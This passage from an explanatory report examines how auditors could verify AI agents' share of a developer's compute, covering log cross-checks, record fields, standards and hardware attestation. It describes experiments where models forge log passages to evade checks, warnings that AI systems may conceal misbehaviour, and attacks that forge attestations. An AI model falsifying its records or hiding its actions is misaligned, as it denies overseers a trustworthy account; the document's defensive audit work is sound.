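| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 43 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 29 |
| People | 37% | 10% | 27 |

Gemini found more altered records than Claude, but only because it flagged far more records overall. Even Claude's 5% false-positive rate would be a problem in an audit where few records are false. If ten records in 1,000 were altered, Claude would catch about five of them and wrongly flag about 50 others.

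Missing passages were especially hard to spot. When asked directly whether a record was faithful, Claude answered no for seven of the 14 records that lacked a reply and for five of the 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected more of the honest records (11 of 14) than of those with a missing reply (eight of 14). Stronger models might notice more inconsistencies, but Zhao's lemma applies to every reader, however capable, if an honest run could have produced exactly the same record.

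The models reading the logs worked out what had gone wrong in the software in 74% to 91% of runs. But each model overestimated the share of its quotations that rested on something other than the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points. A company that asks an AI model to review its agents' logs could therefore get a correct diagnosis along with unjustified confidence in the log.

### What a second writer found

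A second writer is a party or system that keeps its own record of the same events and that the first writer does not control. In Dai and colleagues' experiment, the second writer was the separate ledger. A harness has to call the model and run programs, so the ledger recorded events at both points.

A program then compared the ledger with the harness's record in both directions. Anything in the ledger but not in the record was an omission. Anything in the record but not in the ledger was an invention or a rewrite. An auditor does much the same when tracing jobs from the machines to the report and back. These were the results:

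| Test | False records found | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Aider made to write falsely | 28 of 28 | Not part of this test |
| Altered copies compared with their originals | 98 of 115 | Not measurable |
| New records, read one at a time | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 with only the exceptions named beforehand |
| A third vendor's model, with all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

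Harnesses write some text that they never send to the model, so the comparison needs a list of exceptions. For the new records, the researchers wrote some exceptions after seeing the data, which cut the false alarms from 37 to one, and they acknowledge that this makes the figure unreliable. The test with the third vendor's model is better evidence because they had committed to every rule before the first run. They later applied the same rules to two more harnesses and found 52 of 56 alterations, again with no false alarms on 56 clean records. The count would have been 47 with the script they had registered, but they afterwards adopted a better way of reading one harness's database.

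The ledger also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call per reply from the model. If the model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks again, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. It also drops replies that contain an argument it does not accept. With the third vendor's model, the saved records looked complete and contained nothing false, but they were missing 37 of 412 tool calls (9%), across 19 of 28 runs.

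This fault would not hide any jobs, because the harness refused the calls that were left out. But the model did use compute to write the replies, so a developer that estimated its agents' token use from SWE-agent's records would get too low a number.

Dai and colleagues then tried to defeat their own method. They gave a model the rules, the exceptions and the ledger, and asked it to add one false passage to each of 100 records. All 65 attempts that used new text failed. The other 35 repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record, and all succeeded because the rules checked only whether the model had ever produced that sentence. After a one-line fix, all 50 attempts in a second round failed, including 19 that reused genuine text. The stricter rule wrongly flagged two of 21 clean records from one harness; the original rule had flagged none of them.

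A more serious attack falsifies what the model sees as well as the record. In 14 runs, the researchers modified the harness to report a failed test as passed before the model saw the result. The modification took effect in 11 of them. The ledger of messages then contained the same false result as the record, so comparing the two could not reveal the change. But the part of the ledger that tracked programs showed in all 11 runs that the test had failed. A log of an AI model's conversations is therefore a poor substitute for a log of what its computers did.

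The method also does not check the instructions that the harness writes to the model, and it cannot check the text of a run's last tool output, because the harness never sends that output back to the model. The tasks lasted seven minutes at most, while agents at an AI developer may work for hours or days. Above all, the method relies on the honesty of whoever runs the ledger. The researchers tested this by retrieving the model vendor's own copies of all 708 calls in the third vendor's runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses added later, the vendor returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls, so nobody outside could confirm the other 158.

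### When one company owns every writer

The invented developer owns the harness, the server that runs the model, and the job scheduler. Each can keep a log, and a different team could run each one. Comparing the three logs would expose many faults:

| What happens | Harness log | Model server's log | Scheduler record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harness fails to log a job that an agent submitted | Missing | Shows the agent's command | Shows the job |
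| An agent submits a job under an engineer's account | Shows the agent | Shows the agent's command | Shows the engineer |
| An administrator deletes a scheduler record | Shows the agent's job | Shows the agent's command | Missing |
| Managers run a secret project on separate machines | Missing | Missing | Missing |

Suppose the model server's log contains 4.2 million commands to submit a job, but the scheduler shows only 4.0 million jobs under agents' accounts. Some of the extra commands will have an innocent explanation, for example that the harness never sent them or the scheduler refused them. The auditor would look for the rest among the engineers' jobs, matching commands to jobs by time and program. If 50,000 turned up there, averaging 20 accelerator-hours each, the agents' share would rise from 30% to 32.6%.

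Comparing the three logs is useful only to the extent that the teams controlling them are separate. If one administrator can write to all three, that person can make false entries match. The auditor can check for this with the same tests used for separation of duties. Shared components also need checking. For example, if all three systems get user names from one identity service, a mistake there will make all three logs wrong in the same way.

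Two log writers can appear separate even when one is able to write as the other. In Dai and colleagues' early runs, the harness inherited the password for the ledger's database and could have added entries in the other writer's name, though none of the harnesses did. For the third vendor's runs, the researchers gave each writer its own database role and blocked every network route except the logging proxy. An auditor could ask the developer for the same arrangement, then test it by watching an engineer try to write to the wrong log.

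Kainan and Hershman put the log store and the signing key beyond the reach of the agent's tools. This stops an agent from altering its own logs, but the company's staff can still access the store and the key. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a similar limit. When several agents work together, it makes the operator of the software that coordinates them responsible for keeping a coherent audit trail. At an AI developer, that operator is usually the developer itself.

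How much logs from separate teams can prove depends on who makes the claim. If the research team tells its own management that its agents launched 30% of the work, the scheduler team is a reasonable independent writer because it has little reason to lie for the researchers and they cannot edit its records. Zhao's model fits this case because the audited party is one team. If the company makes the same claim to a regulator, the audited party is the whole company, so all three logs are its own records. An executive with authority over all three teams could have them leave out the same project. By Zhao's argument, such logs can never fully support the claim, however well they agree.

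Internal second writers are still useful in that case, because the company would need people in several teams to cooperate to hide a project, and any of them might refuse or report it. An auditor might reasonably give more weight to three logs that agree than to one. But this is a judgement about how people behave, and it would be weaker at a small company where the same few engineers run everything.

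Dai and colleagues checked for a dishonest operator by comparing their ledger with the model vendor's copies, which they could do because the vendor was a different company. This check would also be lost when a developer runs its agents on its own models, because the developer is then both operator and vendor, and both copies come from the same company.

An outsider therefore needs to observe the events directly and keep its own record when a claim covers the whole company and the company would benefit from an omission. Examples are "We used no more than 38.0 million accelerator-hours" and "agents launched no more than 30% of our work". A witness that signs checkpoints is independent, but it receives only hashes of what the developer chose to record, so it has no record of its own of the events. A cloud provider that counts the hours for which it supplies chips comes much closer, but its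 count covers only its own chips and does not show whether a person or an agent submitted each job.

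## What must a record of AI agent usage contain, and who could falsify it?

To check the claim that jobs submitted by agents used 30% of the accelerator-hours, an auditor needs agent usage records. These show what an agent did, which model it ran on, who authorized it, and how much compute or how many tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) it used. The scheduler record already lists the chips and hours, so the agent usage record has to link to it and add the other details.

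### The fields, and what happens without them

The invented developer's job 4417304 held 128 chips for six hours, or 768 accelerator-hours. If an agent submitted it, the agent's record might contain these fields:

| Field | Entry | What goes wrong if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Experiment agent 0731 | The auditor cannot separate agents' jobs from people's |
| Model version | The exact version, not just the product's name | The auditor cannot tell whether a jump in agents' share came with a new model |
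| Delegated by | An engineer, through agent 0702 | The job seems to have no person behind it |
| Tool and arguments | Submit a job: 128 chips, and the script's hash | Permission for an 8-chip job could pass as permission for this one |
| Permission | The number of the approval that covers the job | The auditor cannot separate approved jobs from unapproved ones |
| Time | 12 August, 09:12:07 | The auditor cannot tell whether the approval came first |
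| Tokens | 41,000 read and 3,200 written | The auditor cannot estimate the compute that the agent itself used |
| Scheduler job | Job 4417304, with the cluster's name | The auditor cannot add the 768 accelerator-hours to the agents' total |

The job number matters most for the 30% figure. Without it, the auditor must match agents' actions to jobs by time, and the developer runs about 38 jobs a minute. The chip count and the script's hash would narrow the possible matches, but agents often launch many nearly identical experiments.

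The scheduler issues a job number only after accepting the job, so the harness cannot record the number when it sends the request. It has to add a second entry once the scheduler replies. The scheduler should also store the agent's request number, so that the auditor can match requests to jobs starting from either system's records. Slurm's comment field is a poor place for that number because the job's owner can edit the comment later.

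Token counts matter because agents use compute even when they submit no jobs. The model that powers them runs on chips, usually in a long-running job that an engineer started. If that job used 1.9 million accelerator-hours to serve research agents, adding those hours to the agents' 11.4 million would raise the agents' share from 30% to 35%. The 30% figure would be correct for jobs that agents submitted, but it would mislead anyone who took it to cover all the compute agents used.

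A model's name and version do not fully identify an agent. Zhao would also record the versions of the agent's tool definitions and of controls such as approval rules. The same model might need a person's permission for large jobs in July but not in September.

### Who submitted the job?

The scheduler's record of who ran a job can be wrong when an agent uses a researcher's account. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft of internet best practices, would give each agent its own identifier and record the person it acts for in a separate field. It advises against identifying agents by fixed access keys, which work for anyone who holds them and do not identify the holder.

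A company can also keep the keys away from agents. In *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026), an agent asks a separate program, called a broker, to act for it. The broker checks the request against a narrow permission, adds the secret key, carries out the action and writes a tamper-evident record. It uses the operating system to identify the calling process, so it does not rely on what the agent reports about itself. If a broker held the only keys for submitting agents' jobs, the scheduler could label those jobs reliably. An engineer could still make the labels unreliable by leaving a personal key where an agent can read it.

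An engineer may approve an agent's script by reading it and launching it by hand, or by clicking "approve" in a chat window and letting the agent launch it. Kasselman and colleagues do not accept the click alone as authorisation and require a link to a permission from a separate authorisation server. Even then, as Zhao notes, the record does not show what the person understood. Asking people to approve every action may also encourage them to accept whatever the machine proposes, so Zhao allows one permission for a defined batch, which an auditor can still check. For example, an engineer might approve up to 40 jobs of at most 128 chips each, to finish by Friday.

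When agents start other agents, the records may not show which person began the work. An engineer might ask one agent to speed up a data-loading program. The agent starts 20 more, and each of these launches ten jobs. The scheduler then shows 200 jobs from 20 accounts the engineer has never heard of. An auditor can trace these jobs to the engineer only if each agent's record names the agent that started it. If one of those links is missing, the auditor can't trace that agent's ten jobs, or those of any agents it started, to a person.

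An individual proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) would record such chains as signed parent and child permits. It would also pair each permit with a later record containing a hash of the request the software actually sent. An auditor could then find requests that changed after they were approved and before they were sent.

### How the definition changes the 30%

Even perfect records do not settle which jobs count as an agent's. Here the invented developer's 38.0 million accelerator-hours fall into five groups. The 1.0 million in the third row belong to the 50,000 jobs that turned up under engineers' accounts when the auditor compared the model server's log with the scheduler. The last three columns show what each definition counts, in millions:

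| How the job started | Hours (millions) | An agent's account submitted it | An agent launched it without a person's approval | An agent launched it or wrote its script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's account, nobody approved the job | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Agent's account, a person approved the job | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Agent using an engineer's account, nobody approved the job | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
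| Person launched a script that an agent wrote | 10.4 | 0 | 0 | 10.4 |
| Person launched a script that a person wrote | 15.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 38.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 22.8 |
| Share | 100% | 30% | 20% | 60% |

The account definition is the easiest to audit, since an auditor needs only the scheduler records and a reliable list of agents' accounts. It is also the easiest to distort, because moving a job to another account changes the result.

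Counting only jobs that no person approved comes closer to measuring how much agents do on their own. This count requires complete approval records and a rule for whether approval of one agent's plan covers the jobs of agents it starts. If an engineer's approval of the first agent's plan covered every job that followed, and such jobs made up 3.8 million of the 6.6 million hours in the first row, the share would fall from 20% to 10%.

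The broadest definition may be the best guide to how far research depends on AI, but it is the hardest to check. The auditor could compare the hash of each script with the hashes of files that agents wrote, but the hashes won't match if an engineer has changed even one character. The criteria would have to specify how much of a script a person can rewrite before it no longer counts as the agent's.

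### What the draft standards ask for

An IETF working group published a draft called AI Identity Management System (AIMS) in September 2026. It has the same authors as the June draft by Kasselman and colleagues, which requires audit logs to be durable and tamper-evident and lists seven items as a minimum for each deployment to record:

- the authenticated agent
- the person or system that delegated the task, if there is one
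- the tool or resource
- the action requested and the decision on it
- the time and a number that links related events
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
- any later withdrawal of access, and the reason

Zhao points out that the September version also has seven minimum fields, which omit the arguments that determine an action's effect. A log could therefore meet the minimum by recording that an agent requested and received permission to submit a job, without recording whether the job was for eight chips or 8,000.

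OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common names for the data that programs report about their own operation. It calls the record of one operation a span. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to a model, and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers agents. OpenObserve lists the core fields as the type of operation, the provider, the model requested, the model that responded, and the number of input and output tokens. Recording both models is useful because a request may use a general name that points to a new version after an update. Prompts and responses often contain personal information, so the log leaves them out unless the company chooses to include them.

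These field names are still changing. Wang (2026) found that the project had not officially released its separate collection of AI conventions by 21 August. Greptime (2026) lists changes in every version from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the provider field and added tool-call details. If the invented developer upgraded in August, a query that used the old name would miss September's entries. The auditor should ask which version each program used and when it switched versions.

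This is how the two drafts compare for a compute claim:

| Field | Kasselman and colleagues | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Required | Covered by the agent conventions |
| Model version | Not in the minimum | Model requested and model that responded |
| Person or system that delegated the task | Required if there is one | Not among the core fields |
| Tool | Required | Covered |
| Arguments | Not in the minimum | Names for tool-call details, added in version 1.38 |
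| Time | Required | Start and end of each span |
| Tokens | Not in the minimum | Input and output |
| Scheduler job | Only a general linking number | Not among the core fields |
| Protection against alteration | Required | Outside the scope of naming rules |

Together they cover everything except the scheduler job. The general linking number could fill that gap, but only if the scheduler stored it too.

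ISO/IEC 24970 is a planned international standard on logging for AI systems of all kinds. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2026) was a draft put to a vote from November 2025 to February 2026. By June the standard had reached its final draft, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026). StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* summarises its contents as common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, for use with a risk management system. A standard this general seems unlikely to require a scheduler's job number, though a developer might decide that it needs one after assessing its own risks. Zhao leaves the standard out of the comparison of current guidance because the text could not be accessed for reading.

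IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026) proposes a signed format for recording whole agent conversations, including messages, tool calls, reasoning and system events. These records would give an auditor much more context than a list of minimum fields, but they would also contain far more of the developer's secrets. The auditor would still need the job number to calculate a share of compute.

### The gap between an action and its saved record

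Even a complete record can be lost if a machine crashes before writing it to disk. If agents produce 1,000 events a second and each entry waits five seconds in memory, a crash could erase 5,000 entries. The jobs those entries describe might keep running on other machines.

Beshane argues that no design avoids this trade-off. If a program answers a request before saving anything, it cannot guarantee that evidence of its answer will survive a crash. Beshane's program makes the choice visible by returning a signed receipt with each policy decision. The receipt is marked "durable" only if the program waited for the computer to confirm that the record was saved. In the faster mode, the receipt marks the record as not yet durable. If saving fails, the program stops accepting requests, because continuing would leave a gap in the log.

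The invented developer's scheduler could refuse any agent's job that arrived without a durable receipt. Waiting about 16 milliseconds for the receipt would hardly matter, since agents submit only one job every two seconds on average. Whoever kept the receipt could later ask the developer to produce the matching record.

An agent that gets no reply may send the same request again, and a simple logger would count it twice. Beshane's program recognises the repeated request number, returns the original decision and adds no second entry. It rejects a request that reuses an old number with different contents.

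It is safer for the harness to save each job request before submitting it to the scheduler, then add the scheduler's reply afterwards. A crash between saving and submitting leaves an entry for a job that never ran, whereas submitting first can leave a job without an entry. An auditor who found a request without a reply would know to look for the job in the scheduler.

A durable receipt can cover a false record, because Beshane's program does not verify the model name, user or time that the caller supplies. If a harness kept reporting July's model after an August update, every later receipt would carry a valid signature over the wrong version. Durability also depends on the disk and operating system working as documented, and it does not mean that a copy exists anywhere else.

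### Who could make the record false?

**Management** can change the published share by choosing another definition, without altering any records. If the developer reported 30% for one quarter under the account definition and 20% for the next under the approval definition, readers might think agents were doing less. If the definition changes, the auditor should have the developer recalculate the earlier quarter's share under the new one. Managers could also have every team leave the same project out of its records.

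**An administrator** can usually alter the records directly, or alter the list that identifies agents' accounts. An outside checkpoint protects only the entries it already covers. The broker and the signed receipts do not protect the remaining entries from an administrator, because Jin et al. and Beshane both exclude attackers who fully control the machine.

**A software fault** can falsify records without anyone intending it. The *Hearsay* experiments found a harness that silently dropped some of its model's replies, and a fault can also corrupt a single field unnoticed. If a harness filled every empty "delegated by" field with the name of the engineer who installed it, that engineer would appear to have authorized thousands of jobs. Auditors can search for values that occur implausibly often and submit test tasks whose correct entries they already know.

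**The agent itself** is a newer concern. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (METR), warns that AI systems may conceal evidence of their own misbehaviour and recommends treating everything an agent writes, including its transcripts and reasoning, as untrusted input. Observability tools, which record and display this material, should be protected like security-critical infrastructure.

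Rein also thinks current AI systems are relatively bad at concealment, because recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and reasoning. Chan and colleagues think agents' work can be easier to audit than a person's because agents write so much down. Both points support keeping detailed logs, but only if the logging tools are secure. METR's *Updates* reports that a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal system for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

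Rein's recommendation places the observability tools under the IT general controls that the auditor tests. The access tests for agents' accounts should confirm that no agent can edit or delete stored logs, or change the settings that control what the tools record. Tests of program changes also need to cover the logging software. A company that uses agents to write most of its code may well ask one to repair a logging program, and that agent would then be changing the software that records its own work. A person who understands the program should review such a change before release, and the auditor should check which version each machine ran.

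## What can hardware attestation prove about a record?

Hardware attestation gives an auditor evidence from a machine's own chips about which version of the logging software it ran. It can show that a genuine device loaded a particular program and that this program holds the key that signs the log. The auditor could also read the developer's deployment records, but an administrator may be able to edit those too.

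### The exchange, step by step

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023; IETF RFC 9334) defines the attestation roles that engineers commonly use. Its "attester" is a device, not an auditor.

| Role | What it does | In the invented developer's audit |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed claims about itself | The server that runs the logging program |
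| Verifier | Checks the claims against a policy | Software that the auditor runs |
| Relying party | Uses the result to make a decision | The auditor |
| Endorser | Vouches for the device's ability to measure and sign | The chip maker |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the hashes of acceptable software | The chip maker for its firmware, and whoever approved the logging program |

The exchange has five steps:

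1. The verifier sends the device a fresh random number, called a nonce.
2. The device collects its measurements, which are hashes of the software it has loaded.
3. A protected part of the device signs the measurements and the nonce with a private key that should never leave it.
4. The verifier traces that key through a chain of certificates to the chip maker, confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the measurements with the approved values.
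5. The verifier gives its result to the relying party.

Without the nonce, the developer could save a good response from July and send it again in September. The nonce proves that the device signed its response after the verifier's request, but Birkholz and colleagues caution that the measurements in the response may be older. If the server hashed the logging program when it started on 1 July, its response on 12 August may still contain the July hash, even if an attacker has since exploited a bug to change the program in memory. The device's state can also change just after it responds. The auditor's verifier should therefore send requests at unpredictable times throughout the quarter.

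A failed check must also have consequences. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind many of these standards, notes in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that results do nothing for security if they are logged where nobody looks. The invented developer's accounting database could, for example, refuse records from any server that failed the check.

### Measured boot and security chips

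A server starts several programs in turn, and each could tamper with the next. In measured boot, each program hashes the next one before starting it. Code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader, the bootloader hashes the operating system's kernel, and the kernel can do the same for an application. Nothing hashes the code in read-only memory, so the verifier has to trust its manufacturer.

The hashes usually go into a security chip called a trusted platform module (TPM). Software cannot write a value of its choice into the chip's boot registers. It can only extend them:

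new value = H(old value || hash of the next program)

The TPM's register works like the hash chain over job records. If an administrator installs an altered kernel, the register ends up with a different value, and no later program can restore the expected one. But the TPM receives the hashes from other components rather than inspecting the software itself, so if the first program supplied false hashes, the TPM would sign them.

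A TPM can also "seal" a key, releasing it only while the registers hold chosen values. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) explains that many virtual machines use a software TPM instead of a physical chip, and that its security depends on the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines. An administrator who controls the hypervisor may be able to undermine the software TPM, so the auditor should ask whether the developer uses a physical or a software one.

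The verifier also needs expected values to compare the registers with. NVIDIA's *TPM Reference Measurements* describes how the company publishes these for each software release of its systems, but only for registers whose values are the same on every machine. If a register depends on local settings, someone else, probably the developer, would have to supply the approved value, and the auditor would need to test how the developer arrived at it.

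### Trusted execution environments and GPUs

Measured boot records what a server loaded, but an administrator can do a lot on a correctly started server without loading anything new. A trusted execution environment protects a program from the administrator. The processor isolates part of the memory, and usually encrypts it, so even the server's operating system cannot read it. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine this way. Running work inside such an environment is called confidential computing.

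TDX's signed statement includes a hash of the virtual machine's initial state, four registers for software loaded later, and 64 bytes that the virtual machine can set to any value. Rezabek and colleagues note that AMD's version covers the launch but has no comparable registers for what happens afterwards.

These environments protect work on the main processor, but most AI computation happens on GPUs. NVIDIA extended the protection to GPUs with its Hopper generation, as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) describes. According to the Trusted Computing Group, newer accelerators can open an encrypted connection that ends inside the confidential virtual machine, so the server's operating system cannot read the data.

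NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what a verifier's result contains, including the nonce, checks on the GPU's driver and firmware, and whether the relevant certificates are still valid. In the documentation for its verification service, Intel advises checking the processor and the GPU together because a GPU check alone is incomplete. One request can cover up to eight GPUs, so the invented developer's 20,000 chips would take 2,500 requests. The results would help the auditor confirm the chip inventory but not the 38.0 million accelerator-hours, because they do not count hours or jobs.

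### Binding a log to the program that writes it

A program can link log entries to itself by creating its own signing key inside the protected environment and putting a hash of the public key in the 64-byte field, which has room for that 32-byte hash and a 32-byte nonce. Once the chip has signed the statement, the verifier knows that a program with the approved hash holds the matching private key. Any entry signed with that private key came from the program, as long as the program never reveals the key. If an administrator installs a different version, its hash will not match the approved one, and the verifier will not accept its key.

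Alternatively, an outside service can hold the key and release it only to a program that passes the check. NVIDIA's *Attestation* describes this arrangement for programs packaged in containers. Software in the virtual machine gathers evidence from the processor and GPU, and a remote verifier decides whether to release the key. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* tells operators to register the hash of the virtual machine's image before releasing any production key.

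The second method is convenient because the same key can survive a restart, but whoever runs the service could copy the key or approve a second program. If the developer runs it, the signature proves little to a regulator. The auditor would do better to run the service or require keys created inside the protected environment. A key created there is lost when the program stops unless the program has stored it securely, so a restart may require a new key and a new check. The auditor should keep a dated list of accepted keys and investigate any gap between the last entry under one key and the first under the next.

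### How a counter exposes a restored old log

A trusted execution environment protects memory but not the disk. Suppose the hypothetical developer's logging program saves a batch of entries every ten minutes and sends a checkpoint to an outside witness every hour. On 12 August the 64-chip job ends at 11:40. At 11:55 an administrator stops the program, replaces its disk with a copy from 11:20, and restarts it, which removes the job's entry from the log. The old copy is genuine, so its signatures verify, and it is consistent with the witness's 11:00 checkpoint.

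A hardware counter would expose the switch. A TPM can hold a number that software can raise but never lower. If the program raises it by one for each batch, starting on 1 July, the counter will be at 6,119 after the 11:50 batch. The restored log ends at batch 6,116. When the program restarts and compares the two numbers, it will detect that three batches are missing and can stop.

The program should save each batch first, then raise the counter, and then report that the batch is safe. If it crashes between the first two steps, the log will be one batch ahead of the counter, which is harmless. If it raised the counter first, a crash before the save would leave the log one batch behind, which would look like tampering.

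The server's operating system usually carries messages between the protected program and the TPM, and could pass on an old reading of the TPM's counter. The program should therefore ask for a signed reading that includes a fresh nonce. The auditor should record which TPM holds the counter, since the developer could otherwise swap in another TPM. Like a checkpoint, the counter cannot restore missing entries.

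Zhang cites a more ambitious design, Attested Append-Only Memory, which puts the append-only log in the trusted part of the machine. It was meant for groups of servers that must agree on one record even though some may be dishonest. The design raises the share of dishonest servers the group can tolerate from just under a third, the limit with ordinary methods, to just under half, and slows the system by about 4%.

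### A scheduler collector at work

Suppose the hypothetical developer runs a small program, the collector, in a confidential virtual machine. Whenever a job ends, Slurm's controller notifies the collector, which adds a signed entry to the log.

In June the auditor reads the collector's source code, compiles it and notes the hash. The developer's copy must be identical to the last byte, which takes some care, because compilers often insert dates or folder names. On 1 July the auditor's verifier checks the server and accepts the collector's key. On 12 August the collector signs an entry for the 64-chip job, and in November the auditor verifies the signature. Here is what the auditor could discover from these checks if someone had interfered or made a mistake:

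| What happened | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| An engineer installed a collector that skips one project | The hash is not an approved one, so the verifier rejected the new key |
| An administrator ran the approved collector on an unprotected server | The server could not produce a valid hardware attestation |
| An administrator restored an old copy of the log | The counter is ahead of the log |
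| An administrator made Slurm report 6 chips instead of 64 | Nothing: the collector signed an entry for 15 accelerator-hours instead of 160 |
| Staff ran jobs on a cluster that does not report to the collector | Nothing |
| The approved collector ignores the earlier runs of restarted jobs | Nothing |

In the first three rows, attestation improves on ordinary logging, because without it an administrator could have replaced the collector or signed entries with its key. In the last three, the total is wrong even though the approved program signed every entry.

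**False inputs.** The signature shows which program signed the entry, but not whether the chip count it received from Slurm was correct. The developer could also move Slurm's controller into the protected environment, but an administrator could still change records with Slurm's ordinary commands, and the auditor would have to review a much larger program. Recorded times can also be wrong. Birkholz and colleagues note that many trusted execution environments have no clock of their own and cannot trust the one outside. If the server's clock ran slow during the 64-chip job and showed two hours instead of two and a half, the job would appear to have used 128 accelerator-hours instead of 160.

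**Missing machines.** The developer could instead run a collector on every server, which at eight chips each means 2,500 servers. If 2,400 respond to the verifier, the other 100 hold 800 chips, with a capacity of 1.77 million accelerator-hours over the quarter. Those servers may be broken or running a secret project. The auditor can ask about them, but the verifier never contacts a server that is missing from its list. Because each chip has its own identity, the auditor can compare the chips that responded with an outside list, such as the chip maker's sales records.

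A hash identifies a program but does not show what the program does or whether it is faulty. The Trusted Computing Group argues that a software hash is meaningful only once it is tied to something like an audit, and suggests that one vetted audit could serve all of a vendor's customers. It also suggests publishing the programs and listing them in a transparency log. This would stop an operator from quietly deploying a malicious version, but it would not guarantee that anyone had read the code.

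The IT general controls over program changes therefore still matter. If the developer updates the collector every two weeks, the auditor will have six or seven versions to review each quarter. The auditor also has to test who can add a hash to the approved list, because that person can get any program accepted.

### Aarne's proposal for a whole data centre

In the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Onni Aarne (2025), who works on compute policy at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, defined verifiability as the ability of a data centre's operator or user to make verifiable claims to third parties about how the data centre is configured and run. Existing technologies form a patchwork, and Aarne proposed extending such checks from single machines to the whole data centre. Aarne would also add tamper-evident security cameras that third parties could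 view and verifiable controls on who enters.

Physical records would help auditors answer questions that they cannot answer from chips alone. Suppose a server stops responding for an hour. The access log could show that a technician entered the room, and camera footage could show whether they opened the server or removed it. An auditor could also use the footage to count the racks and compare the count with the inventory.

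Aarne hopes the checks could also protect secrets, for example by proving facts about a model's general architecture without revealing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. AI companies could continuously prove that they meet security requirements, and governments might one day verify international agreements. Aarne also names commercial benefits, since customers trust systems more when they can check them.

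Some components are already on sale. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists several network and switch chips that support hardware attestation, so a verifier can check more than the processors and GPUs. But Aarne says the complete system still needs research and development, and precise standards, without which governments can't require it or write agreements about it.

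False alarms could be a serious practical problem. The Trusted Computing Group points out that a large AI supercomputer needs almost every component to work, and that one wrong result could lead to hardware worth millions being rejected. If the hypothetical developer checked all 20,000 chips daily and one check in 1,000 failed in error, staff would get 20 false alarms a day. They might soon start dismissing alarms, including real ones.

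Cameras and access logs can also be incomplete or misleading. Cameras may not cover every door, let alone a second building the developer has not declared, and a badge record may not show who carried the badge.

### When the operator owns the machines

Companies designed confidential computing mainly to protect a customer's data from the server operator's software. They generally assumed that nobody would tamper with the hardware. Rezabek and colleagues defend this assumption for large cloud providers, which would lose far more in reputation and future revenue from such an attack than they could gain. In an audit of a developer's own data centre, however, the company that guards the machines might also benefit from a false figure.

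*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) summarises two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which someone who could install a small device inside a server could extract protected secrets. On Intel's systems these can include the keys that sign hardware attestations, so an attacker could forge one. Rezabek and colleagues put the cost of such equipment at under $1,000. TEE.fail also showed that GPU work could run outside the protected environment and still pass NVIDIA's check.

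De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues found a related weakness in newer servers (*DDRop*, 2026). The processor can check that data in memory is encrypted, but not that it is current. A small device can therefore make a protected virtual machine keep using old data, and the researchers used this to forge hardware attestations on Intel TDX.

The TEE.fail attack takes about three minutes but also requires control of the operating system's kernel, according to a news report quoted in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. A burglar would struggle to carry it out in a guarded building, but a developer's own data-centre staff could have both the physical access and the kernel control needed.

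*Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that lets a malicious hypervisor forge valid hardware attestations. An administrator who controlled the hypervisor might therefore be able to fake the evidence meant to constrain administrators. The auditor should check which attacks are known for the developer's exact chips and firmware, and whether the developer has installed the fixes.

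The chip makers mostly replied that their products don't promise to prevent physical attacks. Intel (2025) said this of the first attacks, and added that an optional memory-protection mode on some newer processors offers more protection against one type of attack. It advised those who rely on a platform to understand how it is physically protected. Intel's position did not change after TEE.fail (Intel, *TEE.fail*, 2025). AMD said it planned no mitigations for the same attack (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). But AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates for another problem that requires physical access, even though AMD considers that problem out of scope too. Sakurai thinks a complete fix requires changes to the processor's memory encryption, and that waiting for one is unrealistic as of 2026.

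Several projects therefore try to prove who controls a machine. In Sakurai's design, an organisation signs a certificate for the unique identity number of each of its processors, and the verifier checks that the number in the hardware attestation matches. The extra check takes about five milliseconds. Intel's version is the Platform Ownership Endorsement. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) specifies that owners, cloud providers or fleet managers, not Intel, sign these endorsements.

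An ownership certificate helps a bank confirm that its data is in a reputable cloud provider's building rather than on an attacker's premises. It is much less useful to an auditor who suspects the owner. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines and leaves that risk to the organisation. The certificates could still support an inventory, because the developer would have signed a list of the chips it controls. The auditor would have to check for outdated certificates. The software that generates Intel's endorsements makes them valid for five years by default, so a chip that the developer sold in August could still appear to belong to the developer in November.

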